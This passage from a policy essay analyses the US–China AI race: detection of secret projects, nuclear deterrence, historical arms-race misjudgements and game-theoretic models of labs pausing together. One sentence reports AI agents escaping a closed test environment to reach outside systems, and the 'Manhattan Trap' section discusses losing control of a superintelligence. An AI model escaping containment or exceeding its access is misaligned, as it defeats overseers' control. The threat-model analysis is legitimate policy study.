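Part of the American argument would hold even if China isn't racing, because a Chinese company that wants AGI for ordinary commercial reasons might still build it if every American company stopped. But it would have less reason to skip precautions, and the Chinese government might be more willing to accept limits. The United States could lose that opportunity by treating China as an enemy racing to build AGI first.

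### What outsiders could miss

Outsiders can estimate a country's computing power fairly well, but they can't easily tell who controls it or what it is being used for, as Miles Brundage explains in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). A country can operate a data centre abroad. Better algorithms also let developers do more with the same chips, and satellite images don't show those improvements.

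*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a project to build superintelligence would be very hard to hide, because it would need enormous data centres, a lot of electricity and many researchers. Even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. The argument is persuasive for a huge new project, but less so for a government that quietly tells existing companies to move their chips from customers to research, since the data centres would look the same from above.

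Delaney adds in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that influential people in China seem more likely than Americans to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. They might back a different approach that needs fewer chips. Such a project would be easier to hide, but it would also be a bet against the method that has worked best so far.

### How a lead could become decisive

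The first country to get superintelligence might use it to break into enemy command systems, invent weapons that nobody can stop, and speed up its own economy. A report quoted in the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* compares this advantage to the one the Spanish conquistadors had over the Aztecs.

A small lead could grow into a decisive one if AI took over AI research. In a simple example, two countries each advance one level a month, and the leader is six levels ahead. AI then takes over the leader's research, and the leader starts advancing five levels a month. The follower reaches the same point six months later, but by then the leader has gained another 30 levels, so the gap is now 30. If domination requires a gap of 15 levels, the leader reaches it a little over two months after AI takes over its research.

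With a lead of only two months at the start, the gap would peak at ten levels and neither country could dominate the other. So the closer behind China is, the less likely either side is to win outright. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that reaching a particular level of AI may not be decisive. A country may need to be far ahead, which is difficult when others can copy it.

Rivals who are behind can also steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at security level two or three on a five-level scale, where only level five would stop a determined attack by a powerful state. In the example, a spy who stole the leader's model after two months would erase a gap of 14 levels. Delaney notes that China might still fall behind even with the same model, because it has fewer chips to run it on.

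A superintelligence might refuse to help its owners disempower other nations. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney suggests that this unwillingness would be a strong safeguard. But the owners would have to give the AI that principle in advance, and other countries would have to believe that they had.

### Factories and nuclear weapons

A superintelligence might design weapons much faster than anyone could build them. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the Perry World House volume, points out that even with a brilliant design for drone swarms, somebody would still have to build the factories, and the armed forces would have to make thousands of decisions about how to use the drones. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) adds that production also depends on minerals, energy, engineers and supply chains, and asks what kind of lead Americans mean when they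 warn that China could get ahead. If production matters this much, China's emphasis on factories might bring it more military power than a better chatbot would.

Fearon's main argument is about nuclear weapons, which let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it fairly safe from invasion. Fearon doubts that even superintelligence would let one country conquer another that could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

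To win outright, an attacker would have to stop practically every weapon, in a strike it could never rehearse in full. Suppose a country has 300 warheads and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is only 5 per cent. Even at 99.9 per cent, there is about one chance in four that at least one warhead survives.

An attacker might avoid this problem by disabling the system that commands all the warheads. Fearon suggests disconnecting that system from outside networks. If missile defences became nearly perfect, a country could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities beforehand. He admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. But he thinks anyone who believes AI would have unlimited powers shouldn't want to race for it, because they couldn't trust even their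 own government with such powers.

Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They also point out that a country that fears losing its nuclear weapons, even mistakenly, could be quicker to use them in a crisis.

Fearon's argument seems strong against the claim that the winner could soon conquer China or the United States. It is less reassuring for countries without nuclear weapons. Even a country safe from invasion can lose a smaller war or much of its influence.

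### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the racers' assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and want above all to survive. They argue that on those assumptions racing is extremely dangerous, because a racing country would have to get past three threats before it could benefit from winning.

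If China believed that American superintelligence would leave it defenceless, it might risk cyberattacks, sabotage or even missile strikes to stop the project. China might not attack if it didn't understand the stakes, but then it would have no reason to race. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but Katzke and Futerman doubt that it would succeed. China might also hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

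The winner might also lose control of its AI. A system able to defeat every army would be a catastrophe if it escaped. It would probably have had to improve very quickly to gain such a lead, leaving its developers little time to learn how to control it.

Even if the AI stayed obedient, the few people who commanded it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, and they might use it to carry out a coup. A country that raced to build AI to protect democracy could lose its own democracy this way, especially if it had built the system quickly and in secret.

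Katzke and Futerman conclude that the contest is a "trust dilemma", usually called an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and races only because it fears the other will race. They assign each country a payoff of 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too.

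### Testing the conclusion

That low figure depends on treating domination by a rival as only slightly worse than a mutual race. If domination is worth −10, as in the earlier example of a mutual pause, the required confidence rises to 58 per cent. Someone who assumes that the winner gains a decisive advantage has good reason to use −10.

A pre-emptive Chinese attack is plausible. Delaney gives about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would act against American AI projects and delay them by at least six months. If China did act, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three figures gives about a 25 per cent chance of a forced slowdown. The same estimates imply about a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and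 the United States doesn't back down, which could be a disaster.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, is more sceptical. It argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without nuclear weapons, and that neither would know when to attack, because AI progress has no obvious threshold. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine a war over seemingly harmless research, but they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba.

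The argument about losing control is stronger. If an AI can overpower armies, losing control of it would almost certainly be terrible. But that doesn't settle whether to race, as an example in *The Manhattan Trap* itself shows. Suppose America sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If America thinks Chinese superintelligence would be as bad as losing control, it will build. An agreement that cut the chance of China building it to 5 per cent would reverse the decision.

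The danger of a coup lowers the value of winning, but an American could still prefer that risk to Chinese domination. Katzke and Futerman make a good case that both countries should want an agreement, but not that either should stop if it can't get one. An assurance game can also settle into a race that neither side wants.

Unlike them, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner could dominate, so they lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as if neither country races. They lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of its dangers, and keep the value of holding back alone at 0. Racing then never does worse than holding back, and does better if the rival races. These numbers alone don't justify restraint, though Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the values matters. Cooperation could change that order. If it raised the value of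 mutual restraint from 3 to 4, a country should hold back whenever it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that racing undermines the safety research that is supposed to make it acceptable. A test that finds a model dangerous is of little use to a developer that can't stop without falling behind. Racing also shortens the time researchers have to study each generation of models. Even better alignment wouldn't by itself prevent a war or keep AI from the wrong people. They leave open whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race, but they think real rivals are rarely certain to, and that racing against them makes them more likely to race.

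A defender can reply that America doesn't need a decisive advantage to benefit from being ahead. In a passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei worries that China could dominate democracies with AI-driven drones. Even a smaller lead in drones or hacking could decide a regional war. Katzke and Futerman don't object to keeping a general lead in technology, which they distinguish from racing to superintelligence, so their trap argument doesn't apply to this reply.

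But the less a country would gain by arriving first, the less risk it can justify taking. Suppose losing control of AI or being dominated would each do a country 100 units of harm, while falling a year behind would do 5. If racing raises the risk of losing control by ten percentage points, it adds 10 units of expected harm. That might be worth accepting to prevent domination, but not to avoid falling a year behind. The defender has good grounds for investing in drones, defences and research, but not for rushing to build an AI that nobody knows how to control.

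### Observations that would show a race

Some changes would be better evidence of a race than speeches about leading the world in AI.

| What to watch | If the country is racing | If it isn't racing |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The state moves them from ordinary customers to a few frontier projects | Many companies and cities share them |
| Models | Companies keep the best ones secret even when publishing would pay | Companies publish weights even for world-leading models |
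| Researchers | The state restricts their travel and publications | They move freely between labs and countries |
| Rules | Frontier projects get exemptions from safety reviews | Safety reviews delay frontier projects too |
| Inspections | The state refuses checks that its rival would also accept | The state lets inspectors check its largest training runs |

Most of these signs have innocent explanations. A company may stop publishing weights because it wants to charge for its models, and a government may restrict travel to protect trade secrets. Moving chips away from paying customers is more informative because it is expensive. Several of these changes within a few months would be strong evidence.

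The United States doesn't pass every test for a racing country either. Its leading companies keep their best models' weights secret, and its government promises to win but has let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take such sales as a sign that Washington hasn't raced consistently. If American officials thought that losing the race would mean subjugation, they would be unlikely to let China buy the chips it needs to win.

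## Earlier claims that a rival was about to build a weapon first

Leaders in earlier contests had to guess what their rivals were doing, as outsiders now have to guess whether China is racing. Archives have since opened and participants have talked, so historians can check some of those earlier guesses against what the rivals were actually doing. Four cases stand out: the German atomic bomb, the missile gap, the hydrogen bomb and Soviet biological weapons.

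### The German atomic bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter he had prepared with the physicist Leo Szilard, telling President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible. Einstein (1939) had little evidence about Germany. He noted that it had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovakian mines it had seized, and that a senior German official's son was attached to a Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American experiments.

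German scientists were the first to split uranium, and many people thought Germany might be two years ahead, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who led the work in Chicago, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton had no intelligence about the German work and assumed that German scientists would judge the problem as he did.

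The Germans knew much the same physics as the Americans, but by the end of 1942 they had decided that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb* explains. They never built an industrial programme, whereas the Americans moved from research to production in 1942. The Germans also doubted that anyone else could build a bomb. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013) reproduces a conversation in which captured German physicists hear about Hiroshima, and Werner Heisenberg suggests that "some dilettante in America" has bluffed the authorities.

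British intelligence had concluded by the end of 1943 that the German project was making no real progress. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, replied that he couldn't accept this as final while other explanations remained possible. He was right that failing to find a programme doesn't prove there isn't one, but it is evidence against one. If you think there is an even chance of a full-scale programme, and your spies would notice one nine times out of ten, their finding nothing should lower your estimate to 9 per cent. Groves could answer that even a 9 per cent chance of Hitler getting the bomb was too high.

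The Alsos mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers who followed the Allied armies across Europe, settled most of the doubt about a German bomb in November 1944. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, later wrote that documents from Strasbourg were "irrefutable" evidence that Germany had no atomic weapons. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes him as adding that this was eight months before the first American test.

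The project continued. Joseph Rotblat, who had begun working on the bomb in 1939 because he feared Germany would build one, left on Christmas Eve 1944. He seems to have been the only scientist at Los Alamos to leave because that fear had gone. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that some colleagues who had joined because of Germany stayed to see whether their calculations were right. Others stayed because they thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, or because they feared for their careers. He also remembers Groves saying in March 1944 that the real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have never lifted a finger", according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Turn Back the Clock*.

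The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939 and still defensible in early 1942. The Manhattan Project continued after that fear had gone because the people running it had by then found other reasons to finish.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile, which could reach the United States. It launched the first Sputnik satellites soon afterwards. American analysts then wrote that the Soviet test programme had an extremely high priority and might already be on a "crash" basis. A CIA history (1975) treats that judgement as the beginning of the "missile gap" controversy.

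Three years later, the analysts still couldn't positively identify a single operational launch site outside the known test range. Their secret estimate of August 1960, reprinted in the U.S. State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, therefore relied partly on indirect evidence, such as what Soviet planners would probably want and how Soviet factories usually worked. For mid-1963, Air Force intelligence favoured a forecast of 700 launchers, the director of the CIA 400, and the Army and Navy 200. The Army's intelligence chief complained that much of the direct evidence was negative and that rejecting it led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

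The Air Force, which operated America's bombers and ICBMs, had the most to gain from a high estimate. Weapons and Warfare, a history website, calls the Air Force's intelligence chief the "worst offender" among officers who used the scare to push for bigger budgets. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so they stood to gain from their own lower estimates.

The public mostly heard the high estimates of Soviet missile numbers. *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* (1981) describes press reports that the Soviets had hundreds of operational launchers and the United States had none. In his 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy blamed the Eisenhower administration for the missile gap.

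Satellite photographs largely settled the argument. According to Military Wiki, Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, examined some within days of taking office and said in February 1961 that there was no evidence of a large Soviet effort to build ICBMs. In September the analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, though Air Force intelligence dissented again and still put the number at about 50. The analysts explained in the U.S. State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) that the first Soviet ICBM was probably too cumbersome to deploy widely, so Soviet leaders had built only a few and waited for a better one. Soviet propaganda had encouraged the belief that the force was large.

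The analysts now expected 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963. In an October 1963 estimate, published by the U.S. State Department, they counted 105 to 120 in operation, so the new forecast was about right. Even the lowest 1960 forecast was 70 to 90 per cent too high, and the Air Force's was about six times too high.

The earlier fears had some basis. The Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of NATO targets in Europe. But they were far behind in the weapons that had frightened Americans.

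The United States kept building missiles after officials learned that it was ahead, and by 1967 it had deployed 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs. Officials had told the public that the country needed more missiles because it was behind, but the missile gap was only part of their case. They had other reasons for the build-up, including the need for a force that could survive a surprise attack.

### The hydrogen bomb

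The hydrogen bomb is the best historical support for the argument that "someone else will build it", because the Soviet Union really was working on one.

The debate began after Washington underestimated how soon the Soviet Union could build an atomic bomb. In 1945 most American atomic scientists expected the Soviets to need four or five years. The Soviets tested a bomb in August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. But the physicist Herbert York (1975), in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, recalls that nearly everyone in Washington was surprised because they thought of the Soviet Union as technologically backward.

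Edward Teller and others wanted to respond by building a "Super", a hydrogen bomb hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs. They said the Soviets would get one sooner or later, and that without one, America would become a second-class power or might as well surrender.

The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, advised the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme. It unanimously opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. The committee was very unsure whether any given design would work, but gave a concerted programme a better than even chance of success within five years. Six of the eight members present wrote that the bomb "should never be produced". They thought it "by no means certain" that the Soviets would have one within a decade. They also argued that an American programme would not deter the Soviets from building one, and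 that America's atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate with.

The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop the bomb. They argued that even without inspectors, the United States could probably detect a test. Their proposal resembles a conditional pause, whereas the six wanted the United States not to develop the bomb whatever the Soviets did.

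President Truman rejected the advice and announced on 31 January 1950 that work on the bomb would continue.

*The Race Accelerates* is an account of the Soviet programme by Goncharov, who helped to design the Soviet bomb and later wrote about the programme's official records. Soviet interest began with intelligence reports about American research in 1945. In 1948, after the spy Klaus Fuchs supplied more documents, the government ordered physicists to check whether such a bomb was feasible, but did not order them to build one. Officials had recommendations for a larger programme by mid-1949 but put off a decision. Four days after Truman's announcement, a top-level committee discussed how to speed up the work, and on 26 February the government ordered a bomb.

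Teller was right that the Soviets were interested, but they decided to build a hydrogen bomb after Truman did. His announcement may not have caused their decision. Soviet scientists were already working on the problem and recommendations were pending, so the Soviets might have gone ahead that spring anyway. Still, the order of events undermines the idea that America was merely catching up with a crash programme already under way.

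The Americans tested a 10-megaton hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviets didn't test a true equivalent until November 1955, so *Sakharov's H-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1990) puts the interval at three years. In August 1953 the Soviets had tested a 400-kiloton bomb that got part of its energy from fusion, the reaction that powers a hydrogen bomb, but it used a different design whose power was limited. Counting it as a hydrogen bomb would shorten the interval to nine months.

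American tests also helped the Soviets. After a huge American explosion in March 1954, Soviet physicists realised that an effective design must exist. They had already ruled out one approach and seen the limits of another, which left a two-stage bomb, and within about two months they worked out how to make it. The three-year interval therefore shows how far a follower lagged when it knew that the leader had succeeded.

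### Could both sides have held back?

York, who had directed one of America's two nuclear weapons laboratories, tried to work out what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. He assumed the Soviets would have ignored American restraint. He thought they would most likely not have tested a true hydrogen bomb until 1957 or 1958, because they would have had no American success to spur them on. In his worst plausible case, they would have tested one in 1955, as they actually did.

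Even then, York thought America would have been safe. The partly fusion-powered Soviet test of 1953 would have set off an American crash programme, with better computers than in 1950, and America would have had its own hydrogen bomb between September 1955 and April 1956. Until then it would have had a large stock of atomic bombs, including a 500-kiloton design.

York put the chance of lasting mutual restraint at much less than even, but he still thought it worth trying because failure would have done so little harm. In the earlier inequality, a mutual pause was worth 3, racing was worth 2, and x was the value of pausing while the rival continued. York in effect thought x was only slightly below 2. If it was 1.9, America should have held back as long as the chance of Soviet restraint was above 9 per cent.

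Andrei Sakharov, who contributed several key ideas for the Soviet bomb, was more pessimistic. He wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen an American halt as either a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have pressed on. Sakharov knew the Soviet system well, so his view on whether Stalin would have reciprocated deserves a lot of weight. It counts less against York, who expected the Soviets to continue and thought America could tolerate that. Stalin also died in March 1953, and York mainly hoped that a delay would have left the decision to Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms control.

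### Soviet biological weapons

The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969 and then negotiated a treaty with the Soviet Union that banned such weapons. The two countries dropped on-site inspections from an earlier British draft, according to the arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg's testimony in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2014).

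Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of their own programme at the end of 1971, a few months before they signed the treaty. They violated it from the day it took effect in March 1975.

The Soviets seem to have believed that the Americans were cheating too. In the late 1960s the US government secretly spread false hints that it had a clandestine biological weapons programme. Leitenberg and his co-author Raymond Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake" in a passage quoted in FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, and think it may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the American programme had never ended. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that the two also conclude that Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly thought the United States was doing the same.

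It's hard to know how much the belief mattered. Leitenberg attributes the programme's survival largely to a small group of insiders, who would have found an American threat useful whether or not they believed in it.

The West learned most of the truth from scientists who defected. When Britain and the United States formally complained in May 1990, the Soviets prepared a false reply. According to slides published by CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland, a senior manager of the programme, now known as Ken Alibek, took the reply to a deputy foreign minister, who told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true." The programme continued until at least 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

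Both sides of the debate can cite this case. The Soviets expanded a dangerous programme partly because they believed something false about their rival, as critics of arms-race rhetoric would expect. But the United States stopped its own programme first and signed a treaty, and the Soviets used the opportunity to build more. Anyone proposing an AI agreement without inspections has to explain why it would go better than this treaty did. The betrayal harmed the United States less than it might have, because the country still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

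### Which way the errors leaned

The claim that a rival was close behind or ahead was right about the hydrogen bomb. It overestimated the rival in the cases of the German bomb after 1942, the missile gap, and the American biological programme that Soviet officials feared. But people underestimated the rival in the cases of the first Soviet atomic bomb and Soviet compliance with the 1972 treaty, so always assuming that a rival is doing less than you fear would also have failed badly.

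The errors were mostly about timing. False claims about what a rival would build within the next few years made the Manhattan Project and the missile build-up seem urgent. The Soviet Union did eventually build atomic bombs and a large ICBM force, so someone who claimed only that a rival would build these weapons at some point could say they were right.

None of the programmes stopped when officials learned that the rival was not about to build the weapon. The Manhattan Project shifted its focus from Germany to Japan, and Groves was already thinking about the Soviets. Officials who name AI rivals besides China, as Clayton does, could make the same kind of switch.

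We can't use four famous cases to estimate how often such claims are right. Historians write more about spectacular mistakes than about accurate forecasts, and all four cases involve either World War II or the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union.

AI also differs from these weapons in ways that make restraint easier in some respects and harder in others. Companies sell their models, so outsiders can measure a rival's progress within months instead of waiting for satellites or defectors, although they can't see unreleased systems. But customers want AI whatever China is doing, so developers have more reason than the missile builders had to continue after a scare has passed. York and the advisory committee could also point to a stock of atomic bombs that would protect America if restraint failed. Experts still disagree about whether nuclear weapons would do the same against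 a rival with superintelligence.

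## Whether rivals would slow down if one slowed first

"Someone else will build it" assumes that rivals' plans are fixed, but a lab's plans depend partly on what it expects other labs to do. If one lab slowed down, the others might take its customers, or they might be relieved and slow down too. Economists have worked out when each response makes sense, and the events of 2026 are a rough test of their theory.

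### A prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game

The first table applies the payoffs from the earlier prisoner's dilemma between countries to two labs, with ours first in each cell.

| Prisoner's dilemma | They hold back | They race |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **We race** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Racing is better for us whatever they do, and better for them whatever we do.

If the technology is so dangerous that each lab prefers both holding back to racing alone, the 3s and 4s in the payoffs swap places and the game becomes an assurance game.

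| Assurance game | They hold back | They race |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **We race** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Our best choice now depends on whether they hold back. If p is the chance that they do, holding back is worth 4p to us and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so we should hold back if p is above two-thirds.

In the prisoner's dilemma, "they will build it anyway" is a sound prediction, because the other lab does better by racing even after we have stopped. In the assurance game the prediction may be wrong, because the other lab would rather stop if it expects us to stop. It will race if it thinks we will, and it may think so because it has heard us say that it will build AI anyway.

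In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, Scott Alexander complains that critics answer proposals for a mutual pause as if they were proposals to stop alone. In the second table, the critics' objection applies to the top right cell (0), but the proposal is for the top left (4).

Some heads of AI companies have described their situation as an assurance game. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement", as Fudenberg and Koh report in *Racing to Ruin*.

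These statements are weak evidence about which game the labs are playing. A lab does better in both games if its rival holds back, so even a lab that intended to race regardless would have a reason to say it would stop if the others did.

### When each firm sees the other stop

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms whose technology advances at a steady speed until they stop, after which they can't restart. As the leading firm's technology advances, it creates a growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk comes from developing the technology, so once both have stopped, they can safely keep selling what they have built.

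Each firm compares the rate at which its own progress raises its profits with the hazard rate of disaster. Until the hazard rate is higher, it prefers to continue even if its rival stops. After that, it prefers to stop as long as its rival stops too. Two firms can therefore begin in something like a prisoner's dilemma and move into an assurance game as the technology becomes more dangerous.

If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, neither will go past the point where the two rates are equal when the firms are level. A firm left racing alone at that point would choose to stop. Its rival knows this and can therefore stop first without fear of being left behind. The argument also works with more than two firms.

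For example, suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.5 a year, and the hazard rate starts at 0.125 a year and doubles every year. The two rates meet after two years, and both firms stop. By then they have run a 42 per cent risk of disaster.

The firms could have done better by agreeing on a date to stop. Suppose each firm's progress also lowers its rival's profits by 0.25 a year. When both advance, each firm's profits rise by only 0.25 a year, so they would agree to stop after one year, with a risk of about 17 per cent. If the firms can see each other's progress, the race ends at a definite point, but that point may not be safe. The firms in this model also care only about their profits, so they accept more danger than the people living near them would.

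### Slow news and low trust

A rival may not notice for some time that a lab has stopped. Until it does, the lab that stopped falls further behind and still faces the danger from its rival's work. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the delay is long enough, two firms that would both like to stop may each keep racing because the other does, until a disaster happens. They could also both stop, but neither can bring that about alone.

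The paper's main example uses a hazard rate of 1 a year, a discount rate of 10 per cent, and the same effects on profits as above. In this example, when firms are sure that their rivals are rational, racing forever can sustain itself only if rivals take more than 15 years on average to notice that a firm has stopped. AI labs would notice much sooner.

Lack of trust is a bigger obstacle. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm might be "crazy", meaning that it will never stop, whatever its rival does. They define trust as the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational. If trust is low, the firms always race until disaster. If it is intermediate, they might stop immediately or race until disaster, depending on what each expects of the other. If it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

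Their formulas give these boundaries for the same example:

| Average time to notice that a rival has stopped | Low trust is below | High trust is above |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 7 per cent | 30 per cent |
| 2 years | 9 per cent | 17 per cent |
| 3 months | 6 per cent | 6 per cent |

Two firms whose trust in each other is 8 per cent are in the intermediate zone if the detection delay is four years, and could stop together. If the delay falls to two years, they are in the low zone and will race until disaster. If it falls to three months, they are in the high zone. Faster detection therefore worsens the outcome at first and improves it only when the delay becomes short enough.

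This happens because the firms can stop in two ways. They can stop together on a known date, but then each is tempted to continue until it has confirmed that the other stopped. Faster news reduces what a firm loses by waiting, and if both wait, neither stops. Alternatively, one firm can stop first and hope the other follows. Faster news makes this safer because a rational rival will respond sooner. A two-year delay is short enough to make waiting attractive but too long to make stopping first worthwhile.

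The required levels of trust are low because the example assumes so much danger. A hazard rate of 1 a year means a 63 per cent chance of disaster within a year. With a hazard rate of 0.55 and a two-year delay, the firms need 44 per cent trust. A lab that sees only moderate danger therefore needs more confidence in its rivals before it stops.

A rational rival could behave like the "crazy" type if it thinks the danger is small, as Trump seems to. More evidence of danger might persuade such a rival to stop, but better monitoring would not.

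### Progress that rivals can't see

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow down, pause and resume. In the model, safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and disaster is possible only when the leading firm gets ahead of it. Firms that "pace" advance no faster than safety knowledge does.

Pacing costs the two firms some growth in profits. Suppose profits grow at a rate of 0.25 a year when both firms advance at full speed, and safety advances at 40 per cent of that speed. Slowing to the pace of safety gives up 60 per cent of the growth, or 0.15 a year, so both firms are better off pacing if racing carries a hazard rate above 0.15 a year. This comparison doesn't establish whether either firm would break away.

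In a comparison of a simple racing strategy with a simple pacing strategy, only racing is stable when the danger is low, and only pacing is stable when it is high. In between, either can last, so firms facing the same danger might race or cooperate depending on what they expect. Faster safety research favours pacing, but a race can remain possible even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

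Secrecy encourages labs to race. Labs use their newest models internally before releasing them, so rivals see progress only after a delay. Suppose two labs agree to advance one level a month, but one secretly advances two levels a month. It will be one level ahead if its rival finds out after a month and six levels ahead if its rival finds out after six, so a longer delay makes cheating far more tempting.

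Fudenberg and Koh assume that a hidden system creates no danger until the firm deploys it. That seems too optimistic, since the OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face's systems had escaped from a closed test environment, according to The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving*.

This result is a good argument for putting inspectors inside the labs. In September, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and called this the key step for checking any promise about pace. These evaluators could report a forbidden training run months before the new model appeared.

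### Irving's conditional pause

In reply to Alexander's "Against SURA", Geoffrey Irving proposed a pause that one lab could begin without trusting its rivals very much. A frontier lab would announce that it had stopped capability research, which could mean only its frontier training runs or also smaller experiments aimed at capabilities. It would move the staff to alignment and product work instead of firing them, and resume training if the other labs didn't pause.

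The lab also defines the pause for itself. This is much easier than negotiating a definition with the whole industry, because the lab can base it on its existing teams and projects. It then invites other companies and governments to help strengthen the definition.

The assurance game's payoffs show why being able to resume matters. Suppose the race will last five years. If our lab stops permanently and the others follow, it gets 4, and if they continue it gets 0. Racing is worth 2, so it should stop only if it thinks there is at least an even chance that they will follow. But if it will resume after three months, an unsuccessful pause costs it only about a twentieth of the difference between 2 and 0, which leaves 1.9. Trying is then worthwhile if

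4p + 1.9(1 − p) > 2

which requires only about a 5 per cent chance that the others will follow. If lost customers doubled the cost of failure, the figure would be 9 per cent. The example is kind to the pause because it assumes that a lab can make up most of the lost ground. For a lab only two months ahead, a three-month pause could mean losing the lead altogether.

A company could also promise to pause if others do, instead of pausing first. This promise requires nothing until another company acts, but Irving doesn't think it would be easier to get companies to make it than to get them to pause, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals, which companies don't tend to do. If a competitor cancelled one training run and enlarged another, for instance, its rivals could argue for months about whether it had paused.

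Irving's pause has a similar difficulty. The lab must decide whether any rival has followed, and if it is losing customers, it will be tempted to conclude that none has.

Another objection is about when a successful pause should end. Hahn, in *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention*, asked what alignment research would have to achieve before labs could resume, and who would check. He was responding to Anthropic's June call for a coordinated pause, but his questions also apply to Irving's proposal. Irving says what the lab should do if nobody follows, but if everybody does, the labs still need a way to decide when to restart.

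*Coordinated Pausing* offers a partial answer by tying each pause to a particular danger. If a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses the relevant work and other developers are told to do the same. The developers then study the danger and put precautions in place before anyone resumes. This makes it clearer when the pause ends, though it relies on the tests finding the problem.

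Competition law could also hinder a joint slowdown. The Tribune asks whether American antitrust law would allow the largest companies in a market to restrict production together. Amodei agrees that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. A lab that pauses on its own avoids much of this problem, at least until its rivals start negotiating the terms.

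Some critics fear that a successful pause would last too long. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI depends on huge investment that would be hard to restart if a pause frightened investors. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) thinks there is little risk that humanity would stop AI and then fail to restart it for an extremely long time, because people won't forget about something so useful.

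Grace seems right about the long run, since the reasons for building AI would remain after a market crash. wolajacy's worry is more plausible over a decade or so. But anyone who shares this worry has to partly give up the claim that "they will build it anyway", because a pause that could end the boom would change when advanced AI arrives.

A better objection may be that a pause now uses up goodwill that would be more useful later, when models are more dangerous. If a lab paused for three months and no rival followed, it might find it hard to persuade its investors to try again. But in Gan's model, restraint by a single lab achieves more than a quarter of what a common rule would, so a pause that nobody joins might still do some good.

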